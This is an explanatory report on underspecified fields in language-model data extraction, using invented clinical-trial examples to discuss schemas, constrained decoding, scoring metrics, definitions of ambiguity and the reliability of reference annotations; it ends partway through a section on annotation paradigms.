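# Underspecified Fields in Language-Model Data Extraction

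## How a language-model extraction pipeline asks for a value

Data extraction means reading a document and copying particular facts from it into a table with fixed columns. Accountants do it with invoices, and medical researchers do it with clinical trial reports. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the most common uses of these models in deployed software.

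An extraction pipeline is software that gives a language model documents and a list of facts to find in them, then stores what the model returns. Each fact has a named slot, such as sample_size or country, which the model fills once per document. But a short name often fits several values in the same document. Someone who wants the "sample size" of a trial may mean the number of people who joined it or the number whose results the researchers analysed, and the two often differ.

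Clinical trials make a good running example because the stakes are easy to see. A systematic review gathers the trials on a medical question, often pools their results, and informs guidelines for doctors. In *EviStreams*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) present a platform for review teams that extract data with language models. They point out that one wrong sample size can affect the pooled estimate and, through it, a clinical recommendation.

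### From report to schema

Suppose a pipeline receives this invented report. Researchers tested ibuprofen after wisdom-tooth surgery. They randomised 240 patients, of whom 231 took their assigned treatment and 218 entered the analysis of the main outcome. They registered the trial on 4 March 2021, recruited from 10 May 2021 to 30 September 2022, and held the last follow-up visit on 14 October 2022. The article appeared on 12 June 2023. The trial took place at four hospitals in Brazil and one in Portugal.

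*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 30 items that any report of a randomised trial should contain. Most of the details above are on its checklist, so including them is good practice. The checklist covers the numbers of people who entered each group, received the intended treatment and were included in the main analysis, as well as the date of registration, the periods of recruitment and follow-up, and the countries and sites. Better reporting therefore adds candidate values, and a report that follows the checklist will contain several for a sample size and several for a date.

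The pipeline first converts the PDF into plain text. It then needs a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields to fill. A field is one named slot. In LlamaIndex's *Schema Design and Restrictions*, a guide for users of a commercial extraction tool, a field consists of a name, a type and optionally a description. Here is a schema for three facts about the trial, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

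```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "sample_size": {
      "type": "integer",
      "description": "Number of participants in the study"
    },
    "study_date": {
      "type": "string",
      "format": "date",
      "description": "Date of the study"
    },
    "country": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["Brazil", "Germany", "Portugal", "Other"],
      "description": "Country of the study"
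    }
  },
  "required": ["sample_size", "study_date", "country"]
}
```

The field name, such as sample_size, becomes the value's label in the output. The type restricts the value to a whole number or to text formatted as a date. The "enum" line under country lists the permitted values, so the model can answer "Brazil" but not "Brasil" or "São Paulo". The field description is a note in ordinary language about what belongs in the field, and according to LlamaIndex, the model relies on it when deciding what to extract. The last line makes all three fields required.

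Of these parts, only the name is required. In Databricks' *ai_extract function*, the manual page for an extraction command in a data platform, the simplest schema is a list of names. Given a one-line invoice for $1,250.00, the command returns total_amount as text, or as a number if the schema specifies a number type. The type changes the form of the answer but doesn't help select the amount, which is easy here because the line contains only one.

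A pipeline can also include more than a description for each field. In EviStreams, each field also has rules, examples, and hints about where to look in the article. One rule reads "return the analyzed N, not the enrolled N" (N is the number of participants). The description and these additions together make up the field specification. The schema above has only descriptions, which add almost nothing to the field names.

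### What the model call guarantees

The pipeline now sends the model the text of the report, an instruction and the schema. It may do so in one request or in several. Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ClinicalTrialsHub*, spread the 211 fields of a trial record over eleven modules that run in parallel, so that the model never has to handle the whole list at once. For the invented trial one request is enough, and the model returns a record:

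```json
{"sample_size": 240, "study_date": "2021-05-10", "country": "Brazil"}
```

The record has the right shape because of a feature that providers call structured output. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how it works. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Without a constraint, it may pick a stray bracket and break the format. OpenAI's software therefore turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for legal output. In a process called constrained decoding, the software works out after each token which tokens may come next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, its model at the time scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the constraint added. Anthropic's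 *Structured outputs*, the manual page for the Claude models, promises valid records by the same method.

After the model writes the label sample_size, it must produce the number. The grammar requires a whole number, so it blocks letters and quotation marks, but it allows 240, 231, 218 and even 7. The model's own probabilities determine which number it writes.

The invented report contains three sample sizes, five dates (registration, the start and end of recruitment, the last visit, and publication) and two countries. These combine into 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 different records, each valid under the schema and assembled from true statements in the report. Few people would take the publication date for the date of the study, but a careful reader could defend most of the other combinations.

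The schema also forces a choice. An integer field holds one number, so the model cannot return both 240 and 218. Google's *Structured outputs*, the manual page for the Gemini models, explains that a developer can allow an empty value, null in JSON. But null suits a report that gives no sample size, and this one gives three. Models may not return null often anyway. *Correct and consistent extraction*, a University of Maryland course page, cautions students that models are generally reluctant to answer "I don't know", though this is based on a teacher's experience and not a measurement.

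Even the guarantee that output will match the schema has exceptions. OpenAI lists refusals and answers that hit the length limit. Large schemas are another exception. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested 210 extractions under complex schemas and reports that valid output fell from 51% to 37% when the providers' structured-output modes were switched on, partly because the providers rejected some schemas outright. A schema with three flat fields does not have this problem.

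Nothing guarantees that the values are correct. Google advises developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs", and measurements suggest that these are common. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every returned value with a human-checked answer. GPT-5.4 produced a valid record 99.97% of the time, but only about half of its records had every value right. The best model on text, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of individual values exactly right. In a side test of three models on meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema changed that share by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. The team's company has a model in the ranking. The models date from April 2026 or earlier and ran with reasoning off or at its minimum where possible, so the scores are probably out of date, and the gap between valid form and correct values is the more useful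 finding.

Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, found a similar gap on web pages. Three of the researchers checked every value in 100 schema-valid records against the source page and changed 272 of 858 values, or 31.7%. Because they started from the model's drafts, they may have let some doubtful values stand. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) concludes that teams should report validity and correctness separately. Neither set of figures shows whether a model misread the page or returned a different, defensible value, a distinction that matters a great deal for the invented trial.

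### Scoring the record

Evaluators judge a record by comparing it with reference annotations, or gold labels, which are the values a human recorded for the same fields and document. Kosuri and colleagues take theirs from published systematic reviews, in which two reviewers independently extracted data from each study and resolved their differences by consensus. Suppose the gold labels for the invented trial are 218, 10 May 2021 and Brazil.

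The simplest score is exact match, the share of reference values that the model reproduces exactly:

exact match = fields with identical values / fields in the reference

Here that is 2/3, or 0.67. The measure can count a difference in wording as an error. Singh and colleagues note that "USA" scores zero against "United States", so some of the errors in their ranking are of this kind. Many evaluations therefore loosen the comparison. Kosuri and colleagues match numbers and tidied-up text by fixed rules and compare free text with a second language model, which they use for 34% of their comparisons.

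Some fields hold lists, and there a model can go wrong in two directions, by adding items or by leaving them out. A true positive is an item that the model returned and the reference also contains. A false positive is an item only the model has, and a false negative is one only the reference has. Then:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

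F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference for a hypothetical trial lists four countries and the model returns three, two of them correct, precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.57. F1 always lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot score well by listing every country. With many fields, researchers either pool the counts into a single F1 (micro-F1) or average the F1 scores of the individual fields (macro-F1).

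For a field with exactly one value per document, a wrong answer usually counts twice, as a false positive and as a false negative. If the model always answers, precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of correct answers.

An F1 score depends on what counts as a match. Park and colleagues compared extracted records with registry entries for 100 trials. Their best model, GPT-5.1, reached an F1 of 0.980 when they checked only whether the field was present, and 0.890 when the value had to agree too. GPT-5.1 also judged whether differently worded values agreed, which may have raised its score slightly. *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for literature reviews, scores open-ended fields more leniently because its precision formula credits correct items even if the reference lacks them.

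None of this would get 240 marked correct. A judge that compares it with 218 will correctly call the two numbers different. EviStreams shows the source sentence for each value, and a reviewer who checked the one for 240 would find that it fully supports the number. Yet the model gets the same score as one that miscopied 240 as 204.

Exact match and F1 compare a model with a reference. One can also compare two annotators, two models, or two runs of the same model, and ask how often they give the same value. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who guess will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

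kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of cases in which the two agree, and Pe is the share one would expect by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. As an illustration with made-up numbers, let two annotators read 100 trial reports and note whether each trial ran in more than one country:

| | B: yes | B: no |
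|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| A: no | 10 | 60 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 reports, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.80. Each says yes 30% of the time, so by chance both would say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of cases and no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, for a chance agreement (Pe) of 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. If each annotator had said yes half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. For a field like sample_size, with hundreds of possible answers, chance agreement is close to zero and kappa is close to the raw percentage.

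A model can return the same answer on every run and still be wrong, for example by always giving the number of people randomised when the reference records the number analysed. Low agreement between human annotators suggests a problem with the field itself. Nobody measured agreement when reviewers created Kosuri and colleagues' reference data, so we don't know how often two careful reviewers would have recorded different numbers.

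Databricks states in its notes on the oldest version of its command that if the text contains more than one candidate for a field, the command returns only one. The manual gives no rule for which. Newer versions accept types and descriptions, but an integer field still holds a single integer. In the invented trial, the model returned 240 for sample_size without being told whether the field meant the number of patients randomised, treated or analysed.

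## What makes an extraction target underspecified

A field is underspecified when its specification allows two or more interpretations that lead to different answers. Suppose researchers randomised 120 patients, analysed 112 and saw 104 through to the last visit. Eight of the people who left early had already recorded their pain scores, so the researchers could include them in the analysis. If the pipeline has a field called sample_size with no description, any of the three numbers could fill it.

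Someone studying recruitment would want 120, someone pooling results would probably want 112, and someone asking whether patients can tolerate the treatment might want 104. The numbers aren't interchangeable, since participants excluded after allocation are unlikely to be representative of everyone in the study, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide to the reporting checklist for trials.

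### Readings and the values they give

Write s for the field specification and d for a document. A reading r is a rule precise enough to fix an answer for every document, and r(d) is its answer for document d. R(s) is the set of readings that s leaves open. For the bare name sample_size, R(s) includes at least these:

- participants randomised, with r(d) = 120
- participants analysed, with r(d) = 112
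- participants who completed the trial, with r(d) = 104

Now collect the answers that the open readings give for one document:

V(s, d) = { r(d) : r in R(s) }

The field is underspecified on d if V(s, d) has more than one member. Here it is {104, 112, 120}.

Whether a field is underspecified can depend on the document. In a trial that randomised 60 people and lost none of them, every reading of sample_size above gives 60. If 30 of the 50 trials in a review were like that, the field would be underspecified for only the other 20. A developer who happened to test the pipeline on five of the 30 clear reports would not see the problem.

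A description works by removing readings from R(s). "Number of participants in the study" removes none of the three, while "number of participants randomised" removes two. The EviStreams rule to return the analysed number, not the enrolled one, removes 120 but still doesn't specify a complete reading. Hopewell and colleagues ask trial authors to state the number analysed for each primary and secondary outcome. If the researchers analysed 112 patients for pain and 109 for sleep, both numbers obey the rule. Their checklist also uses the heading "Sample size" for how the researchers determined the size of the trial, so a reader who knows the term from there could defend the planned number, say 130.

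Examples can also rule out readings. An example pairs a document with its correct answer, so it rules out only the readings that give a different answer for that document. The 120-patient trial with the answer 112 rules out both the randomised and the completed count, but the 60-patient trial with the answer 60 rules out nothing, because every reading gives 60.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) is an early statement of this problem for language models. It uses "task ambiguity", a term from earlier machine-learning research, for cases where more than one task is consistent with the instructions or labelled examples. Each of its test sentences has two features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. If that sentence is labelled X and the instruction doesn't name the category, X could stand for either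 feature. The label on a sentence about an animal indoors would show which one it is.

The definition's weak point is the phrase "leaves open". R(s) can't include every rule one could invent, since nobody would defend using the number of pages as a sample size. A reasonable standard is that a careful reader who knows the subject could defend the reading, but careful readers disagree about which readings are defensible. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, built a dataset of underspecified questions and kept one well-known collection out of the main part, partly because its annotators had been inconsistent about how much uncertainty makes a question underspecified.

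R(s) also depends on what the reader already knows. Huang (2025) explains in *Who won the last elections?* that people routinely leave out what their listeners can fill in from shared background. This makes conversation efficient. For a review team that has always pooled analysed patients, sample_size may have only one plausible reading. A model that receives only the field name and the report doesn't have that background.

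### Five problems that look similar

An unexpected number in the sample_size column can have other causes, and rewording the field won't cure most of them.

The most obvious is model error. If the model returns 102, which no reading gives, the value lies outside V(s, d) and the model is wrong. Whether an answer counts as an error depends on the specification. Kosuri and colleagues count it as a genuine model error when a model takes the number for the whole trial instead of the analysed number for one treatment group, but the same answer would be defensible if the specification were only a field name. A value inside V(s, d) can also come from a mistake, since a model looking for the analysed number might copy 104 from the next column.

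Sometimes the field description is precise but the document is ambiguous. Suppose the description is "participants analysed for the main outcome", and the researchers report that 112 patients kept a pain diary and 104 came to the last visit, then write that they "analysed these patients". Nobody can tell which patients "these" are. Tamkin and colleagues make the same distinction with the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The task of finding out who "her" refers to is clear, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information to do it. The definition above assumes that a document yields one answer once the reading of the description is fixed. When it doesn't, only the people who ran the trial can resolve the ambiguity.

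An unclear field can be mistaken for an unclear document. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of AI that detects prostate cancer on MRI scans, sorts extraction discrepancies into source ambiguity, annotator error and extraction error. It treats source ambiguity as a limit on the accuracy of any method, and only extraction error as correctable by revising the prompt. It has no class for an unclear field. A dispute between 120 and 112 would probably be classed as source ambiguity, and the team would conclude that no prompt could resolve it, although adding the word "analysed" would. Kosuri and colleagues include a class for fields with two defensible readings.

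Missing information is a different case. If the field is for the number of participants who completed the trial and the report gives only the number randomised, say 120, the right answer is null. But if the specification has no rule on whether to substitute another number, null and 120 are both defensible. *Beyond human gold standards*, a study of extraction from abstracts, found that 22 of 1,020 abstracts gave no sample size of any kind.

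Vagueness is the hardest related problem to distinguish from underspecification. If a schema replaced sample_size with a field called trial_size, whose permitted values were "small" and "large", a trial of 120 could be either, because "large" has no sharp lower limit. Huang contrasts ambiguity, where a phrase has a few distinct meanings, with vagueness, where the meaning varies along a scale. The thesis borrows an example about coffee beans: at $1.50 a pound they aren't expensive by most standards, at $20 they are, and at $9.25 it's hard to say.

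The definition can handle vague words if each possible cut-off counts as a reading. For example, if a large trial is one with at least c participants, sensible people might accept any c from 100 to 200. A trial of 60 is then not large under any reading, and a trial of 500 is large under all of them, but the answer for a trial of 120 depends on the cut-off. So a vague word makes a field underspecified only on documents near the border. The original sample_size field has a different problem, because 112 and 120 are both exact counts and no cut-off would help anyone choose between them.

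Finally, 120, "n = 120" and "one hundred and twenty" are the same value in different formats. They don't count as different answers, because the definition applies to values after software has put them into a common form. Two answers differ only in format if a fixed rule could convert each into the other without going back to the document, as with "24 months" and "2 years". "May 2021" and "10 May 2021" differ in content, because no rule can supply the missing day.

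### Kinds of open choice

The table gives an invented example of each common kind of choice, all from trial reports.

| Open choice | Field | What the report contains | Defensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thing the name refers to | sample_size | 120 randomised, 112 analysed, 104 completed | 120, 112 or 104 |
| How fine the answer should be | location | A named hospital in Porto, Portugal | The hospital, Porto or Portugal |
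| One value or many | dose | 200 mg in one group, 400 mg in the other | 400 mg, or both doses |
| Whether to infer | blinding | Tablets for one group, injections for the other, no mention of blinding | Null or "not blinded" |
| Whether to calculate | standard_deviation | A standard error of 1.5 | Null or 15.9 |
| Which category takes a borderline case | setting | A dental clinic inside a hospital | "Hospital" or "dental clinic" |

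Fields extracted from court records can be underspecified too. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (Knap, Kvapilíková et al., 2026) extracts facts from Slovak verdicts on drink-driving and on driving despite a ban. A single verdict can include the dates of the offence, a breath or blood test, and an earlier judgment, so a field called "date" can have three candidates. A place can be a full address or just a municipality. One driver's breath test showed 1.27 mg/l of alcohol, and a second test about half an hour later showed 1.09. The field for the reading needs to be either a list that can hold both values or a single value with a rule for choosing between them.

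Differences in level of detail are easy to mistake for differences in wording. *SciLitBench* places fields on an "ambiguity spectrum", with a paper's publication date at the clear end and its approach, results and limitations at the open end. Limitations are hard to score partly because people phrase the same point differently, and partly because one person lists three broad limitations where another lists nine narrow ones. A more tolerant scoring method can handle differences in phrasing, but someone still has to choose the level of detail.

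A list of permitted values doesn't settle whether a model may infer a value, because that depends on what counts as evidence. Knap and colleagues, for example, had a field for the status of the driver's licence. If a verdict doesn't mention a revoked or missing licence, annotators may disagree about whether to record the licence as valid, even if they all understand what "valid" means.

Calculation raises a similar question. A verdict may give a driving ban as a start date and an end date, and the annotator then has to work out its length or leave the field empty. Kosuri and colleagues found human reviewers who had recorded converted doses, values read off graphs and back-calculated standard deviations, though the papers reported something else. For a mean, the last of these uses a short formula:

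standard deviation = standard error × √n

With a standard error of 1.5, the calculated standard deviation is 15.9 if n = 112, 16.4 if n = 120, and 15.3 if n = 104. If sample_size is underspecified, the standard deviation is therefore underspecified too, even when the extraction instructions allow the calculation.

Calculated values are also prone to ordinary mistakes. In *Beyond human gold standards*, individual human reviewers did 23 percentage points worse on sample size when they had to calculate it, for instance by adding up the treatment groups. A mismatch in such a field could therefore be an arithmetic error rather than a different interpretation of the field.

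Categories can have borderline cases even when they don't lie on a scale. Knap and colleagues recorded why the police had stopped each driver, and their annotators disagreed about erratic driving. Some classified it as suspected intoxication and others as a traffic violation. It is plausibly both, so the categories overlap, and defining each more sharply might not remove the overlap. The annotators needed a rule for which category to choose when both apply.

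One field can leave several of these choices open, and the possible readings multiply. If sample_size could refer to any of three groups of people, could mean the total or the number per treatment group, and could allow or forbid a fallback when the number is missing, it has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 readings. For many reports, most of the 12 will give the same value, so the number of readings is a poor guide to how much trouble a field will cause.

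### Other definitions

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, study prompts for whole applications and define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, such that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". Their running example is a travel assistant whose prompt doesn't say whether to remind people about visas. The second half of their definition is similar to the one in this report, which refers to values instead of behaviours. They also discuss conditional requirements, such as a visa reminder that matters only for trips abroad. These resemble a field that is clear for most documents but underspecified for a few.

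The word "essential" builds somebody's priorities into the definition, though, and people's priorities differ. When Yang and colleagues drew up requirements for their experiments, they asked three annotators which ones were important and kept any that at least one person chose. For extraction, it seems better to separate whether sample_size has several defensible answers on a given report from whether the review team would be upset by the wrong one. "Omission" is also a little narrow, because a description can mention the relevant stage and still be ambiguous. In "number of participants included", for example, "included" could mean included in the trial or in the analysis.

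Linguists start from the wording. Huang and colleagues call a question underspecified if nobody can determine a unique interpretation without further context, and they sort such questions into four types:

- A necessary part is missing, as in "what's the capital?" with no country.
- A word or name has several possible referents, as with "the Giants", who could be a football team or a baseball team.
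- The perspective or level of detail is open. The First World War "broke out" at one moment politically and at another militarily.
- The standard is open, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches.

It isn't obvious where sample_size belongs in the taxonomy. The field could be missing a part (the sample size at which stage?) or leave the perspective open. Huang accepts that a question can fall under more than one type, since the taxonomy is meant to help models detect underspecified questions. It is less useful for repairing a field. Rules on inference and calculation don't fit naturally into it, because they can be missing even when every word is clear.

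Another difference is that Huang and colleagues gave their models questions without any accompanying text, whereas an extraction pipeline always supplies a document, which may resolve the ambiguity. For example, "What's the capital?" can't be answered on its own but is easy to answer from a one-page profile of Portugal. The definition of an underspecified field therefore has to mention d as well as s.

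Still, the research on questions gives some idea of which choices come up most. Huang reproduces a count by Min and colleagues (2020), who examined 100 questions typed into Google. The most common source of ambiguity, at 39%, was which event the question referred to. Another 27% concerned a property of the subject, such as whether the length of a television season includes a special episode (25 episodes or 26). This is similar to whether a sample size includes dropouts. The proportions for extraction fields could be quite different.

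### A choice nobody considered

Suppose the person who wrote sample_size had only ever seen trials without dropouts, and had never thought about the difference between randomised and analysed patients. The field is still underspecified by the definition above, even though its author had no requirement in mind to omit. R(s) depends on the specification and what a careful reader could make of it, and the 120-patient trial has three defensible answers whatever the author was thinking. This seems right, since the model must output one number whether or not the author had a requirement in mind. It would also be odd to exclude such fields when they may be the typical ones. Yang and colleagues think developers are at least as likely to miss a gap as not to care about it.

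H. L. A. Hart describes this problem in law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The lawmakers were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, but then a child brings an electric toy car. Hart argues that the lawmakers' aim is itself indeterminate here, because they never considered whether quiet matters more than the child's fun. When they settle that question, they make their original aim more definite.

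A field can be underspecified because its wording is incomplete or because its author hasn't yet decided what it should record. If asked about the 120-patient trial, the author may immediately answer 112, because the team is going to pool the results. The author then had a definite aim that the wording didn't fully express. But if asked about a crossover trial in which each of 120 patients takes both drugs in turn, for 240 courses of treatment, the author may have to decide which number to record. In that case, it is doubtful that the model could have missed an intended answer, because there may not have been one yet.

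Whether a field is underspecified should be judged only against the documents that the pipeline will actually process. A collection without crossover trials, for example, doesn't need a rule for them. Without this limit, Hart's argument would make every field underspecified, because nobody can foresee every case and so every rule is open somewhere. The limit also means that a field can become underspecified when somebody adds new documents, even if the schema hasn't changed.

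Trying to settle everything in advance also causes problems. Hart warns against fixing a rule around features of the plain case and then applying it blindly to cases nobody foresaw. Defining sample_size as the first number in the trial's flow diagram would be precise, but in many reports it would return the number of people assessed for eligibility, including those who never joined the trial.

Some authors will say they don't mind whether the model counts randomised or analysed patients, but they may still mind if it switches between the two. Together, the 120-patient trial and a second trial that randomised 80 people and analysed 70 have 200 randomised patients and 182 analysed patients. If the model returns 120 for the first trial and 70 for the second, each value is defensible on its own, but the total of 190 is neither the number randomised nor the number analysed.

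## What counts as the intended answer

The intended answer is the value that the person who commissioned the extraction would accept on reflection. Evaluators rarely have it. They have a reference annotation instead, and they usually count the model as wrong whenever its output differs. Suppose the reference annotation for the 120-patient trial is 112, the number analysed, and the model returns 120, the number randomised. Calling this an error takes four assumptions:

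1. The person who commissioned the extraction intended one answer for this field and this document.
2. The annotator knew which answer that was.
3. The annotator recorded it correctly.
4. The scorer would have recognised the same answer in other words.

If any of these is false, the mismatch shows only that two values differ.

### Testing the assumptions

The first assumption often fails for clinical trials. *An empirical investigation of the potential impact of selective inclusion of results*, a study protocol, lists the ways one trial can produce several results that all fit a review's definition of an outcome. The trial's researchers may have used several measuring instruments or time points, analysed different sets of participants, or calculated estimates with and without statistical adjustment. A review team that hasn't ranked these options has no single intended answer. *Caveat emptor*,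 an article on the same problem, warns that without rules set in advance, the choice of result "may be arbitrary or data-driven".

Even if the team intended one answer, the annotators may not have known it. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) had two experienced researchers redo one pooled result from each of ten published reviews, from choosing the eligible studies to extracting the data and running the calculations, without seeing the original results. In eight of the ten, the pooled estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. Five still differed after Hamilton's team had dealt with discrepancies in the choice of studies and the data. The main remaining causes were extraction errors by the original reviewers and incomplete reporting, including unclear rules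 for selecting results. Even experienced researchers couldn't reliably work out a rule that nobody had written down. The differences rarely mattered for the medical conclusion, since only one blinded replication changed the direction or statistical significance of a result.

Doctors have the same difficulty with patient records. In *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records*, physicians listed the other illnesses of cancer patients, and some didn't list kidney stones under "kidney disease" because they didn't consider the stones relevant to cancer treatment. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, a second human annotator matched the reference on 75.5% of values from breast reports, while GPT-4 matched it on 84.0%. The annotator may have been careless or may have understood the questions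 differently, and an exact-match score isn't enough to determine which.

The third assumption is that the annotators wrote down what they meant to. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked every record on which one of two models had disagreed with the annotators. The annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 supposed errors and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. Nobody rechecked the records on which the models and annotators agreed, though both could have made the same mistake there. Correcting the reference only where a model disagrees with it can raise the model's score but never lower it.

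Sometimes an annotator deliberately records something other than their best guess. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a well-known dataset of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous. Its creator put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, which is sensible if someone might eat them, but didn't keep a record of which ones they were. A model that correctly answered "unknown" for one of these would be marked wrong because the mushroom is labelled poisonous.

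Checking the same annotator twice doesn't reveal such conventions. For *SciLitBench*, the researchers waited 8 to 12 weeks, then repeated 250 of their decisions on which papers to include and reached a kappa of 0.992. This shows they applied their rules consistently. They acknowledge that it doesn't show whether independent annotators would have given the same answers across all the fields.

The last assumption concerns the scorer. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) describes models that extracted "delivery" as the subject of the sentence "It arrived so fast". The guidelines allowed only words that appear in the text, so the scorer treated a sensible answer as a hallucination. More lenient scoring can cause the opposite problem. In *From archive to resource* (2026), a language model compares extracted values with curated ones and marks "Oral"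 as partially correct when the reference is "Oral Gavage" (giving a substance through a tube into the stomach). The researchers count partial matches as true positives. If the person who commissioned the extraction needs to distinguish tube feeding from swallowing, the score will be too high.

### How often a mismatch is the model's fault

Kosuri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on extraction. They ran EviStreams with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies in four collections: 43 trials of ibuprofen for children's pain after surgery, 43 studies of diagnostic tests for oral cancer, 29 trials of gum-disease treatment in people with diabetes, and 10 trials of antibiotics for jaw surgery. Micro-F1 ranged from 0.741 to 0.898, but within each collection the three models scored within 0.05 of one another. This could mean that the models are equally good, or that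 something they share, such as the reference data, limits all their scores.

The team then looked for the cause of every discrepancy in 52 of the studies. They included all 10 antibiotic trials and chose the other 42 studies to cover the lowest-scoring fields. A language model proposed a cause for each of the 1,003 discrepancies, and an expert in review methods checked every proposed cause.

| Cause of the discrepancy | Share |
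|---|---|
| Reference value wrong, blank or falsely marked "not reported" | 27% |
| Reviewers followed a convention that the article doesn't mention, such as converting a dose | 24% |
| Field has two defensible readings and no rule for choosing | 11% |
| Same answer in a different form | 6% |
| Model error | 30% |
| Impossible to decide | 2% |

The researchers call the first four rows, which add up to 68%, methodological. Of the 298 model errors, 138 were omissions, where the model left out a whole row of a results table or answered "not reported" when the article gave the value. In the other 160, it took a value from the wrong place, such as another treatment group or time point.

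The researchers describe only the 11% as underspecified, but many of the 24% probably are too. For example, the reference may contain a back-calculated standard deviation that the model did not give. If the review team wanted calculated values, the reference has the intended answer and the model missed it, although nobody had told the model to calculate. If the team wanted only printed values, the model was right. The label "unstated convention" fits both cases. Together, the two rows give a rough upper figure of 35% for discrepancies caused by fields that could be read in more than one way, slightly more than the share caused by model error.

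These percentages describe discrepancies, not error rates, and most of the discrepancies come from studies chosen because they covered badly scoring fields, which may be unusually unclear. The expert started from a model's draft labels and may have accepted some doubtful ones. The researchers were also evaluating their own platform, which looks better if discrepancies are blamed on the reference data. Without a measure of agreement between the original reviewers, nobody can tell how many of the 1,003 discrepancies a second careful human would also have produced.

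However, the study's field definitions came from the same review protocols that the original reviewers had used, and the team refined the specifications on pilot articles from the same collections. About 110 discrepancies still came from fields with two defensible readings. A hastily written schema would probably produce more such discrepancies.

### A ceiling on the measured score

Mixed conventions in the reference answers limit how well any model can score. In a hypothetical review of 50 trials, sample_size is clear for 30. For the other 20, it could mean either the number of participants analysed or the number randomised. The annotators had no rule for choosing, and recorded the number analysed for 14 of these trials and the number randomised for 6.

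A model that always follows A and never misreads a report will match 14 of the 20 open trials, or 70%. Let u be the share of documents on which the field is open, and p the share of those on which the annotators chose A. Then the overall scores for perfect reading are:

always A = (1 − u) + u × p

always B = (1 − u) + u × (1 − p)

With u = 0.4 and p = 0.7, the first is 0.88 and the second is 0.72. A model that picks A at random 70% of the time, independently of the annotators, matches them on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the open trials and scores 0.83 overall. Imitating the annotators' mixture therefore scores worse than always making their more common choice.

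Suppose the team wants the number randomised. A model that returns it perfectly scores 72%. Another model that always looks for the number analysed, but miscopies it in one report out of ten, scores about 79% (0.9 × 0.88, assuming no miscopied number happens to match the reference). Based on these scores, the team would choose the second model, even though it looks for the wrong number and sometimes miscopies it.

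The 70% is a ceiling only if the model can't predict which convention the annotators used for a given report. If one annotator handled all the dental trials and always recorded B, a model with enough examples could learn the pattern and score above 70% without making the table more useful. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that pushing agreement past the limit set by a task's ambiguity can mean fitting noise and the annotators' personal biases.

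They also propose a way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task. Two new annotators receive the model's instructions and label a small sample. If h is the new annotators' error rate against the reference and m is the model's, then

error due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

If people miss the reference 10% of the time and the model misses it 20% of the time, the formula attributes 6.7 percentage points of the model's error to the task and 13.3 to the model. Xu and colleagues designed the formula for ordered scales, such as ratings of student work, and apply it separately to near misses and larger ones. For extraction, it's a rough guide at best. If an unclear field causes both people and the model to miss the reference 20% of the time, the formula still attributes half of the model's error to the model. The extra human test is the useful part because it shows how well a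 careful person does with only the written instructions.

### One reading or a record of several

Annotators can disagree about a field because nobody chose a reading, or because the project left it open to learn how people's judgments differ. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset creators should choose between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Prescriptive annotation asks everyone to apply one view, which the guidelines spell out. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own views and treats the labels like survey answers.

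They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 annotators. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
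|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Giving annotators the short definition didn't produce more agreement than asking for their personal opinions. One-line field descriptions may have the same problem, although hate speech is a more contested subject than sample sizes. High agreement also doesn't prove that the guidelines describe what the project needs.

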